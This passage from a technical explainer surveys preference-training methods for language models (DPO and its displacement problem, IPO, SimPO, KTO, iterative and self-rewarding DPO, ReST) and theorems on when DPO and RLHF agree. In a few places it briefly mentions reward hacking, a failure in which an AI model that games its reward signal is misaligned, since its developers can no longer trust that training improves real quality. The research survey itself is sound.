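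In their most worrying experiment, they had two chat models answer unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better than compliant answers, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. The training was meant only to increase refusals, but it cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

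The two models had generated these responses themselves, so training on a model's own outputs does not always prevent displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) nevertheless predicts that it helps, because it reduces a related problem called the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's probability raises the scores of all the others in proportion to the probability they already have, so the most likely token gains most. If the rejected response was already very unlikely, pushing it down further mostly concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. A model's own responses are seldom that unlikely, so they cause less squeezing. They can still cause displacement, because two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, and similarity makes displacement worse.

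Razin and colleagues concede that displacement may often be harmless, since DPO has improved many models' general ability to follow instructions. When hundreds of answers would be acceptable, the probability that one good answer loses can easily shift to another. Displacement is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable, as with refusals or the correct solution to a maths problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO weakened maths and reasoning. Training can also go wrong when the chosen response's probability rises. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), it rose as intended, but so did the probability of a third, non-preferred response that had been likely after supervised fine-tuning.

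### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, adjusted for length, DPO no longer reduced refusals. Adding a supervised term that rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* keeps the hard pairs and trains on them separately with an optimiser that doesn't use gradients.

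Other remedies change the loss. DPO-Positive (2024) stops the chosen response's likelihood from falling, while *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response based on the current probabilities of both responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability constant, so any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO's loss itself permits displacement. The same loss results whether drift from the reference model is penalised over all possible responses or only over those in the dataset. In the second case, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it, the best policy cuts each response in the dataset to 37% of its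 reference probability or less.

Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, so the effective β grows as the response becomes rarer. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response's probability doesn't change. To reach a margin of 2, DPO must make the rejected response 485 million times less likely, while SquaredPO must make it only about nine times less likely, so the pressure to lower its probability ends much sooner. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

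Other methods leave the loss unchanged. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* recommends supervised training on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is not so unlikely when DPO starts to lower its probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser to avoid directions in which the loss curves steeply, where it finds that lowering the probability of rejected responses does the most damage.

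These fixes may do harm if they go too far. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effect of raising the probability of chosen responses from that of lowering the probability of rejected ones, and suggests that lowering the rejected ones may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. A loss that barely lowered the probability of rejected responses would be close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones.

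### What DPO assumes, and what IPO, SimPO and KTO drop

DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption as RLHF's usual reward model, but the assumption may do more harm in DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a response that labellers always prefer to another. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite gap in reward, so the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability however large β is. When a dataset has one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous, even if a fifth of people would have chosen the other response. The reward model in RLHF has the same problem in theory, but developers regularise it in practice, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early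 helps.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives each pair a finite target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2},$$

where τ plays the part of β. At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5. A gap of 7 costs as much as a gap of 3, so training pulls back a policy that has gone too far. IPO aims to maximise how often the policy's responses would beat those in the data, which doesn't require a hidden reward for each response. It doesn't cure displacement. Log-ratios of +2 and −1 give the same IPO loss as −5 and −8, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

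DPO also assumes a suitable reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the supervised model that generated the pairs or, if it isn't available, a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. The choice matters because training changes probabilities relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even a perfect IPO loss can leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 3,000 times as likely, raising the chosen response's relative log-probability by the target of 5 still leaves the rejected one about 20 times as likely. The same thing happens with DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that in almost half of the training pairs DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token.

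SimPO drops the reference policy and uses that average as the reward:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, keeps long responses from scoring badly just because they are long. Training aims for the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin, γ. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a strong baseline's and corrects for length, SimPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO. Without the division by length, the win rate was 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Training with SimPO took about 20% less time than with a standard DPO implementation.

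SimPO has no explicit constraint on drift, though, and relies on a low learning rate and varied data to limit it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while degenerating. They also found that a larger γ tends to lower the likelihood of the chosen responses, so SimPO doesn't rule out displacement.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024) trains on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For a desirable response, the loss falls as σ(β(log-ratio − z)) rises, where z estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy overall. For an undesirable response, the sign inside σ flips. A crude change that makes a desirable response more likely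 but affects everything else too also raises z, so it lowers the loss only a little.

Data of this kind is easier to collect, for example from approval buttons. KTO also copes with an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and KTO still beat DPO. On a test of school maths problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. The researchers recommend DPO for paired data with little noise or contradiction, because KTO largely ignores examples that look too hard, some of which are worth learning.

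Scoring responses separately does little to prevent displacement when β is small. With β at 0.1 and z at 0, the total KTO loss rises only from 0.925 to 0.932 when the log-ratios of the desirable and undesirable responses fall from +2 and −1 to −5 and −8. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate lowers the implicit rewards of both kinds of response.

| Method | Training data | Assumes Bradley-Terry? | Needs a reference policy? |
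|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | Pairs | No | Yes |
| SimPO | Pairs | Yes, with a margin | No |
| KTO | Single responses, marked good or bad | No | Yes, in its standard form |

All four methods still need data that cover the responses that matter. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO gets no preference signal about a response that never appears in the dataset. In a real network, updates on other responses still change that response's probability. DPO's equivalence with RLHF also requires a policy class that can represent the optimal policy. Without one, the two methods can produce different policies.

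It isn't clear that any of these variants is better than DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured win rates of 44.7% for SimPO, 40.3% for DPO, 35.6% for IPO and 33.1% for KTO. The KTO paper, by contrast, ranked KTO above DPO. Each team found its own method best, which is a reason to discount both rankings somewhat. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

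### The case for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues supported their derivation with three experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Both methods optimise the same objective, and this version of PPO used the true reward, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation.

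On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. When the same policies summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. This was early evidence that a policy trained only on fixed pairs could generalise to new kinds of prompt.

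In the dialogue experiment, DPO performed about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much compute for everyday use. The experiment provides little evidence about PPO, because the only PPO model tested was a public one that did no better than the base model. These results established DPO's reputation, but later comparisons with better-tuned PPO are more useful for choosing a method now.

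The practical argument for DPO has held up better. Its training data are fixed before training starts, so a team can read every example, repeat a run on the same pairs, and trace unwanted behavior back to the data. In RLHF, the training text depends on what the policy samples during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) credits DPO with needing less compute and being more stable, and Lambert regards the lower barrier to experimenting as its most important effect. DPO still needs some tuning, and practitioners took a while to discover that it works best with surprisingly low learning rates.

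DPO also avoids the usual form of reward hacking, because it doesn't optimise responses against a separate reward model. Its loss favours only responses that a labeller preferred to an alternative. However, displacement can still move probability to responses that no labeller has judged. Because DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, developers may not notice this until they test the finished model.

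## Iterative methods: sample from the model, label the outputs, train, repeat

Iterative methods keep DPO's loss but collect new comparisons as the model changes. Researchers call this iterative DPO if they collect the comparisons in rounds, or online DPO if they sample from the model at every training step.

### One round, step by step

1. Sample *k* responses to each prompt in a batch from the current policy.
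2. Have a labeller score or rank them.
3. Keep the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected, and drop the prompt if the two tie.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Either keep the original reference policy or replace it with the policy just trained.
6. Start again from the new policy, with new prompts or the same ones.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe of this kind in *RLHF Workflow*. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a reward model ranked the responses. For variety, they drew half the responses at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. Each round started from the previous round's weights. Retraining the original model on all the pairs so far would have taken twice as long, and they saw no drop in performance from skipping it.

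The four responses in the GRPO example scored 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. Iterative DPO pairs the 1.2 response with the −0.2 response and discards the other two, so the policy learns from only one of the six possible pairs. GRPO would have made the 0.6 response slightly more likely, but in iterative DPO that response has no direct effect.

Labelling also discards the size of the gap between the two scores. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1.4 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 80% of the time, but the pair records only which response won. Scores ten times closer together would produce the same pair, although they imply a 53–47 split. A labeller that always picks the higher score makes every preference look unanimous, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's penalty for drift fails in that case. Drawing the winner at random, with an 80% chance for the higher-scoring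 response, would preserve the gap on average but add noise.

Some methods use more of the information in the scores. *REBEL* (2024) trains the gap between the two implicit rewards to match the gap between the scores, which is 1.4 here. DPO would keep widening the gap beyond that point, because its loss there is still 0.22. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses every score. It applies the formula for the optimal policy to the sampled responses alone, which makes the sum Z easy to compute, and trains the policy towards the resulting distribution. If the four responses start with equal shares and the ratio of reward to penalty is 1, their target shares are 45%, 24%, 20% and 11%. In a preliminary test on a 410-million-parameter model, the method ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, against 52.4% for DPO. But each prompt had only two candidates, so the test can't show whether using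 the middle scores helps.

### Who supplies the labels

The DPO loss needs to know only which response won, so anything that can compare two responses can act as the labeller.

| Labeller | Is there a learned judge? | What the labels draw on | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | New human judgements | People can still tell which response is better as the responses improve |
| Reward model | Yes | Comparisons collected earlier | Its rankings stay accurate on new outputs |
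| Another language model | Yes | That model's training and its instructions | Its preferences match people's |
| Automatic checker | No | Known answers or tests | A response that passes is actually good |
| The policy itself | Yes, the policy | The policy's own judgement | It recognises good responses more reliably than it writes them |

Only people supply new evidence about what people want. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the developers of Llama 2 started with about 1.5 million comparisons and gathered another 1.4 million during training. Few teams can afford to collect that many, and Xiong and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of people in their own experiments.

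Most iterative schemes make the same substitution, and so bring back the reward model that DPO removed, but they still omit RLHF's reinforcement learning. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), for example, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts on a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became the preference pair. The algorithm in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) can also score samples with the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO. This avoids a separate reward network but still relies on a learned score.

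Labels from a reward model can help even though they contain no new human judgements. Xiong and colleagues compare the process to semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on a few labelled examples labels many more. They hypothesise that a reward model learns to rank responses from fewer comparisons than a policy does. If so, labelling the policy's samples with the reward model can transfer what the reward model has learned to the policy.

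In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the purpose-built reward model with a large version of Google's PaLM 2. At every training step, the policy, a small version of PaLM 2, wrote two responses, and the large version chose between them. Because such judges can favour whichever response comes first, the researchers had it score each pair in both orders and averaged the results. When they instructed the judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its answers were still better than the supervised model's. Making the same change to a reward model would normally require retraining it. The judge still does a reward model's job, though, and its accuracy can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded.

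An automatic checker can label outputs without learned judgement. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems. They formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a solution that reached the right answer and one that didn't. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after successive rounds of training. The checker tested only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could still count as correct. The shrinking gains suggest that the model had learned most of what it could from a fixed set of problems.

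### Self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy to label its own outputs. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one from 0 to 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the scores varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three per response, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This produced 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO. The improved model then generated and scored 6,942 pairs for the second round.

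| | After supervised training | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Multi-turn conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The second row shows that the model got slightly better at judging without any further examples of judging. The supervised examples had already raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, far more than the two DPO rounds added. The first row probably overstates the gain in quality, because the average response became 2.3 times as long and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favour longer responses. However, the researchers also judged later versions to be better in a blind test on 50 prompts. Agreement with people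 also depended heavily on the judging prompt. With a different five-point prompt, the model's agreement before the judging examples was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

Nothing in this loop corrects a mistaken preference that the model holds consistently. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for a response is the log-probability that the model already gives it. Training then makes likely responses more likely, which helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right and reinforces its errors if not. The judge may also stop improving while the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that this limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking, and describes an extension called Meta-Rewarding that addresses the problem.

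### ReST: imitate the good samples

An older approach also works in rounds but doesn't use rejected responses. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that alternates between two steps. In the "Grow" step, the policy generates many responses and a reward model scores them. In the "Improve" step, the policy learns to imitate the responses that score above a threshold, usually with the ordinary supervised loss. Developers can repeat the Improve step on the same samples, raising the threshold each time. With the four scores above, a threshold of 0.5 would keep the responses that scored 1.2 and 0.6, and a threshold of 1 would keep only the first.

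Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. On a German-to-English dataset, the average reward was 70.9 after supervised training, 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and 83.1 with a second Grow step. PPO reached 71.6 using about as much data as one Grow step. The reward model that produced these scores also selected ReST's training data, so the scores are good evidence that ReST optimises the reward but weaker evidence that it improves translations. Human raters did prefer ReST's translations to the supervised model's.

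*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) replaced the reward model with a right-or-wrong check for maths and coding. Every round, it fine-tuned the original base model on the latest correct samples. This did about as well on the target tasks as continuing from the previous round's model, and it transferred much better to other tasks. Gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting a small set of problems.

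Pang and colleagues tested whether discarding incorrect samples wastes information by training on their first-round solutions with three different losses. Imitating only the correct solutions gave 65.2% accuracy, but it raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. The standard DPO loss on pairs of solutions gave 61.8%, and the probability of the correct solutions fell, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments on displacement. Pang and colleagues' own loss, which adds an imitation term for the chosen solution to the DPO loss, gave 73.1%. In this experiment, the rejected samples helped only when the loss also kept the probability of the correct solutions from falling.

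*ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising beginnings of solutions, samples new endings from the policy, and trains on those endings with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. On coding tasks, it did better than both plain GRPO and a version of ReST that used DPO.

### How often to draw new samples

Methods differ in the delay between sampling and training. Ordinary DPO has the longest delay, because it uses a single batch that developers never refresh. Yuan and colleagues refreshed their batch once, and Dong and colleagues drew new samples for each of three rounds. Guo and colleagues had the shortest delay, sampling at every step. PPO's delay is almost as short, since it takes only a few steps on each batch.

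Within a round, the samples go out of date as the policy is updated. With 20,000 pairs and batches of 128, one pass through the data takes about 156 updates, so the last pairs come from a policy that is 155 updates old. Smaller rounds keep the samples more recent but require switching between sampling and training more often. They can also make drift easier to control, which is why *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) split 790,000 maths prompts into rounds of about 160,000. Experiments that vary the age of samples are needed to show how much round size affects quality.

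Online DPO isn't the same as reinforcement learning, even when it samples new responses at every update. Each update changes both the loss on the current pair and which responses the policy will produce next. REINFORCE comes from differentiating the effect on which responses the policy produces. Guo and colleagues leave that effect out of the gradient and treat the two sampled responses as fixed data, so their update is exactly the DPO update for that pair.

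### Which pairs to compare

Pairing the best response with the worst reduces the chance that the labeller has their order wrong, because that chance falls as the gap in scores widens. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would 45% of the time reverse the order of the responses scored 0.6 and 0.4.

Xiong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which one policy makes the best use of the existing data while a second explores responses whose rewards the data leave most uncertain, without moving too far from the first. If the true reward is a linear function of *d* features, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the optimum grows roughly as *d*²/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons. Nobody can compute this uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so Dong and colleagues use the best and worst samples as a substitute for two policies that differ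 widely.

The rule works less well when all the samples are alike. *AIPO* (2024) notes that a model's responses to one prompt tend to be similar in quality and format, which makes them hard for a reward model to rank. It suggests that this is why iterative DPO drifts towards long, uninformative answers. Its loss therefore requires a larger margin when the reference model also gives the chosen response the higher probability, and a smaller margin when it doesn't. *PILAF* (2025) instead changes how the policy generates the responses to be compared. In iterative DPO, it achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than the alternatives tested, including best-of-N sampling.

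When people supply the labels, comparisons cost much more than extra samples. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and a developer may be able to afford labels for only one or two. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) work out how to allocate a fixed labelling budget across all prompts before collecting any labels. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO-trained policy falls short of the optimum. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single matrix that measures how informative the pairs are. In experiments on film reviews and dialogue, choosing pairs to improve this measure gave better results for the same number of labels. The theory assumes that the policy class can represent the optimal policy.

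Selecting preference pairs carefully doesn't always improve results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with "active" selection in online DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. It gave little or no improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help in one fragile setting, when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness. Some runs with random pairs collapsed there, lowering average benchmark accuracy by about 10 points, while active selection preserved it.

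These findings don't contradict Han and colleagues, because Oh and colleagues tested a simpler selection rule and drew new samples throughout training. But the findings suggest trying random pairs first when an automated judge makes labels cheap. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a less expensive rule for a pool of responses that already have scores. For each pair, the rule multiplies the gap between the two scores by the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the wrong order. Suppose the policy ranks the 1.2 response above the −0.2 response by a margin of 3, but ranks the 0.6 response below the −0.2 response by 0.5. The products are 0.07 and 0.50, so the rule selects the second pair, from which the policy has more to learn.

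### Whether to reset the reference policy

After each round, developers must choose which model the policy should stay close to in the next one. Dong and colleagues always used the original supervised model, even though each round started from the latest weights. Pang and colleagues used the model from the previous round.

The choice changes what the method is optimising. Suppose the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum. With a fixed reference policy, every round has the same target. With a reset after each round, the exponential factors multiply, and after *T* rounds the policy is

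$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/*T*. In the three-response example with β = 1, one round would raise the best response's probability from 20% to 53%. A second round with a reset would raise it to 80%, the same as a single round with β = 0.5, and a third would raise it to 93%. With a fixed reference policy, it would stay at 53%. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe resetting as closer to maximising the reward without a penalty.

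In practice, rounds stop well short of the optimum, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction. Resetting the reference policy makes most sense with a labeller that developers trust, such as an answer checker. If the labeller is a reward model that may be wrong about unfamiliar responses, a fixed reference policy gives some protection against its errors.

### The case for working in rounds, and what it requires

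The main advantage of iterative methods, which RLHF shares, is that the training data reflect the model's current behaviour, so the labeller can reject new bad behaviour in the next round. After three rounds, Dong and colleagues' model won 31.3% of its length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for a model trained with ordinary DPO.

Developers get this without most of the components of reinforcement learning. They don't have to train a value model or choose a clipping limit, and the gradient of the loss on each pair is exact. PPO typically has to keep the policy, value model, reward model and reference policy in memory at once. In an iterative method, developers can generate all the samples, then score them, then train, using software and hardware suited to each job. Pang and colleagues sampled on one machine with eight older graphics processors and trained on eight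 machines with eight newer ones each. Working in batches also suits human labellers, who can't respond at every training step. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that developers can also inspect the data between steps and may spot reward hacking before training on it.

Iterative methods depend on a labeller that stays accurate as the outputs change. As in RLHF, a reward model fitted beforehand can become less accurate as the policy changes, and Guo and colleagues note that fresh samples don't remove this problem. Even a slight bias in the reward model can affect the policy. Scores from Dong and colleagues' reward model had an average correlation of only 0.06 with response length, yet the trained policy wrote much longer answers than the supervised model, and they tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward. Such errors can build up over rounds, since each round trains on outputs from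 a policy shaped by earlier labels.

The starting model must also be good enough to produce useful contrasts. With a right-or-wrong checker, iterative DPO, like reinforcement learning, needs both correct and incorrect samples for each problem, so successful training gradually leaves fewer problems that can provide pairs. Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the correct set so that problems the model never solved could still provide pairs. Because other problems had become too easy, they also raised the sampling temperature in the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

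## When the three methods should reach the same result

In ordinary RLHF and in most iterative schemes, a reward model trained on the original preference pairs scores the policy's new samples. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask how this could help. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds none. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that says processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. By this argument, DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, should do at least as well as the longer procedure, but it does worse in most published comparisons.

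The argument applies only if both methods start from the same information. A reward model trained on extra comparisons, or a larger language model acting as judge, adds information. The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. The puzzle therefore needs a more exact statement of when the methods should agree.

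### The equivalence theorems

Swamy and colleagues' first theorem leaves out the reference policy. RLHF then maximises average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and the implicit reward of a response is its log-probability (taking β as 1). The main assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly those reward functions that are log-probabilities under some policy in the policy class. If both stages of RLHF and the direct method also find the exact optimum of their objectives, the two methods produce the same policy, however many preference pairs there are and whatever responses they cover.

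The proof has two steps.

1. The loss for fitting the reward model and the loss for fitting the policy directly are the same formula on the same pairs. If the two classes match, both searches cover the same functions and find the same one, so the fitted reward is the log-probability under the directly trained policy.
2. With the entropy term, the ideal policy for a reward gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponential of a log-probability is the probability itself, so the ideal policy for this reward is the one that direct training already found. Reinforcement learning can only return to it.

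If several functions fit the pairs equally well, the same argument shows that the two methods share the same set of solutions.

A second theorem covers ordinary RLHF and DPO by restoring the reference policy and the KL penalty. DPO's ideal policy is now the earlier solution multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled, and a network that can represent both factors may be unable to represent their product. The theorem therefore also assumes realisability, meaning that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, avoid this assumption by matching the reward class to DPO's implicit rewards instead of to plain log-probabilities. The methods then reach the same result even if neither the reward class nor the policy class contains the truth.

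Matching is a strong condition because the reward model and the policy are not guaranteed to be able to represent the same functions, even when they differ only in their last layer. The reward model gives one number for a finished response, while the policy's implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

Fresh samples can also be redundant. SPIN, a relative of online DPO, treats human-written answers as chosen and the policy's own samples as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same average update as supervised fine-tuning on the human answers. Lowering the probability of all the policy's own samples with equal weight is equivalent to REINFORCE with a constant reward, so those updates average to zero.

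*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes the further condition that the RLHF-optimal policy must make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. That doesn't seem necessary when labels follow Bradley-Terry. Suppose the reference policy gives A 90% and B 10%, B's reward is higher by 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives B only 23%, although labellers prefer it 73% of the time. DPO reaches exactly this policy, because its implicit reward gap is 1, which minimizes the loss. The two methods therefore agree even though the policy they reach usually gives the worse response. The condition makes more sense if equivalence means agreeing about which response should be more likely.

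### When a model class is too weak

Shi and colleagues keep exact optimisation, assume unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry, and study what happens when a model class doesn't contain the target it is meant to learn. They measure each policy by its net value under the shared objective, computed with the true reward.

| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class is too weak |
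|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF is at least as good |
| **Reward class is too weak** | DPO is at least as good | They tie if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

When both classes are adequate, online DPO has the same optimum too. With suitable pair sampling, such as PILAF, its updates also point in nearly the same direction as RLHF's. This approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly. In a test on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's lead over online DPO grew as rewards were scaled up from 0.4 to 4, so methods with the same optimum can still differ in how well they approach it.

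One very small policy class is enough to show the other cases. There are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the policy has a single adjustable number, t:

$$\pi(A) \propto e^{t}, \qquad \pi(B) \propto e^{-t}, \qquad \pi(C) \propto 1.$$

The reference policy is t = 0, where A, B and C are equally likely. Training can't make both A and B more likely relative to C, because any change that raises one lowers the other.

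Suppose A and B each have a reward of 1 and C has 0. Comparisons of A with C raise t, comparisons of B with C lower it equally, and comparisons of A with B favour neither direction. DPO therefore stays at t = 0, with a net value of 0.67, however bad C is. An adequate reward model learns the true rewards, and reinforcement learning then optimises the policy within the class. At β = 0.1, the best policy puts almost all its probability on either A or B, which nearly eliminates C at the expense of the other good answer and gives a net value of 0.89. Fresh comparisons don't help DPO here. In a version with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues calculate that online DPO ends at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO, even with PILAF's sampling.

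The reverse case uses the same rewards of 1, 1 and 0, but the policy can take any form, while the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit gives all three the same score. Since no response scores higher than another, reinforcement learning returns the reference policy, which has an expected true reward of 0.67. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it finds the true optimum, which splits nearly all the probability between A and B and has an expected true reward of 0.96.

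When the reward and policy classes are both too weak but match, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Shi and colleagues show this with responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and t between −2 and 2. A higher t is better because A is the best response, but labellers also prefer B to C, and those comparisons lower t. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO and RLHF stop at t = 0.76, with a net value of 15.6. In online DPO, the policy samples B less often as t rises, so comparisons of B with C become too rare to limit t. It reaches 2, with a net value of 20.3.

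In this example, the true source of the preferences judges every new pair. If the fitted reward model labelled the pairs instead, choosing each response as often as its scores predict, online DPO would also stop at 0.76, because that policy fits the labels perfectly whichever pairs it samples. The theorem therefore supports collecting fresh human judgements on fresh responses much more than it supports the usual practice of having an old reward model label them.

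If both classes are too weak and don't match, there is no general ranking of the methods. Shi and colleagues construct some examples that favor RLHF and others that favor DPO, but these prove only that a difference is possible. In one example, a reward model that fits the comparisons better leads RLHF to a policy that is worse than DPO's by about 0.000005 in net value.

It isn't obvious which case applies to real systems. Shi and colleagues think an inadequate policy class is a more common problem than an inadequate reward class, because a policy has to represent something more complicated than a reward. InstructGPT's model sizes might suggest the opposite, since its 6-billion-parameter reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

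### Sparse rewards and limited data

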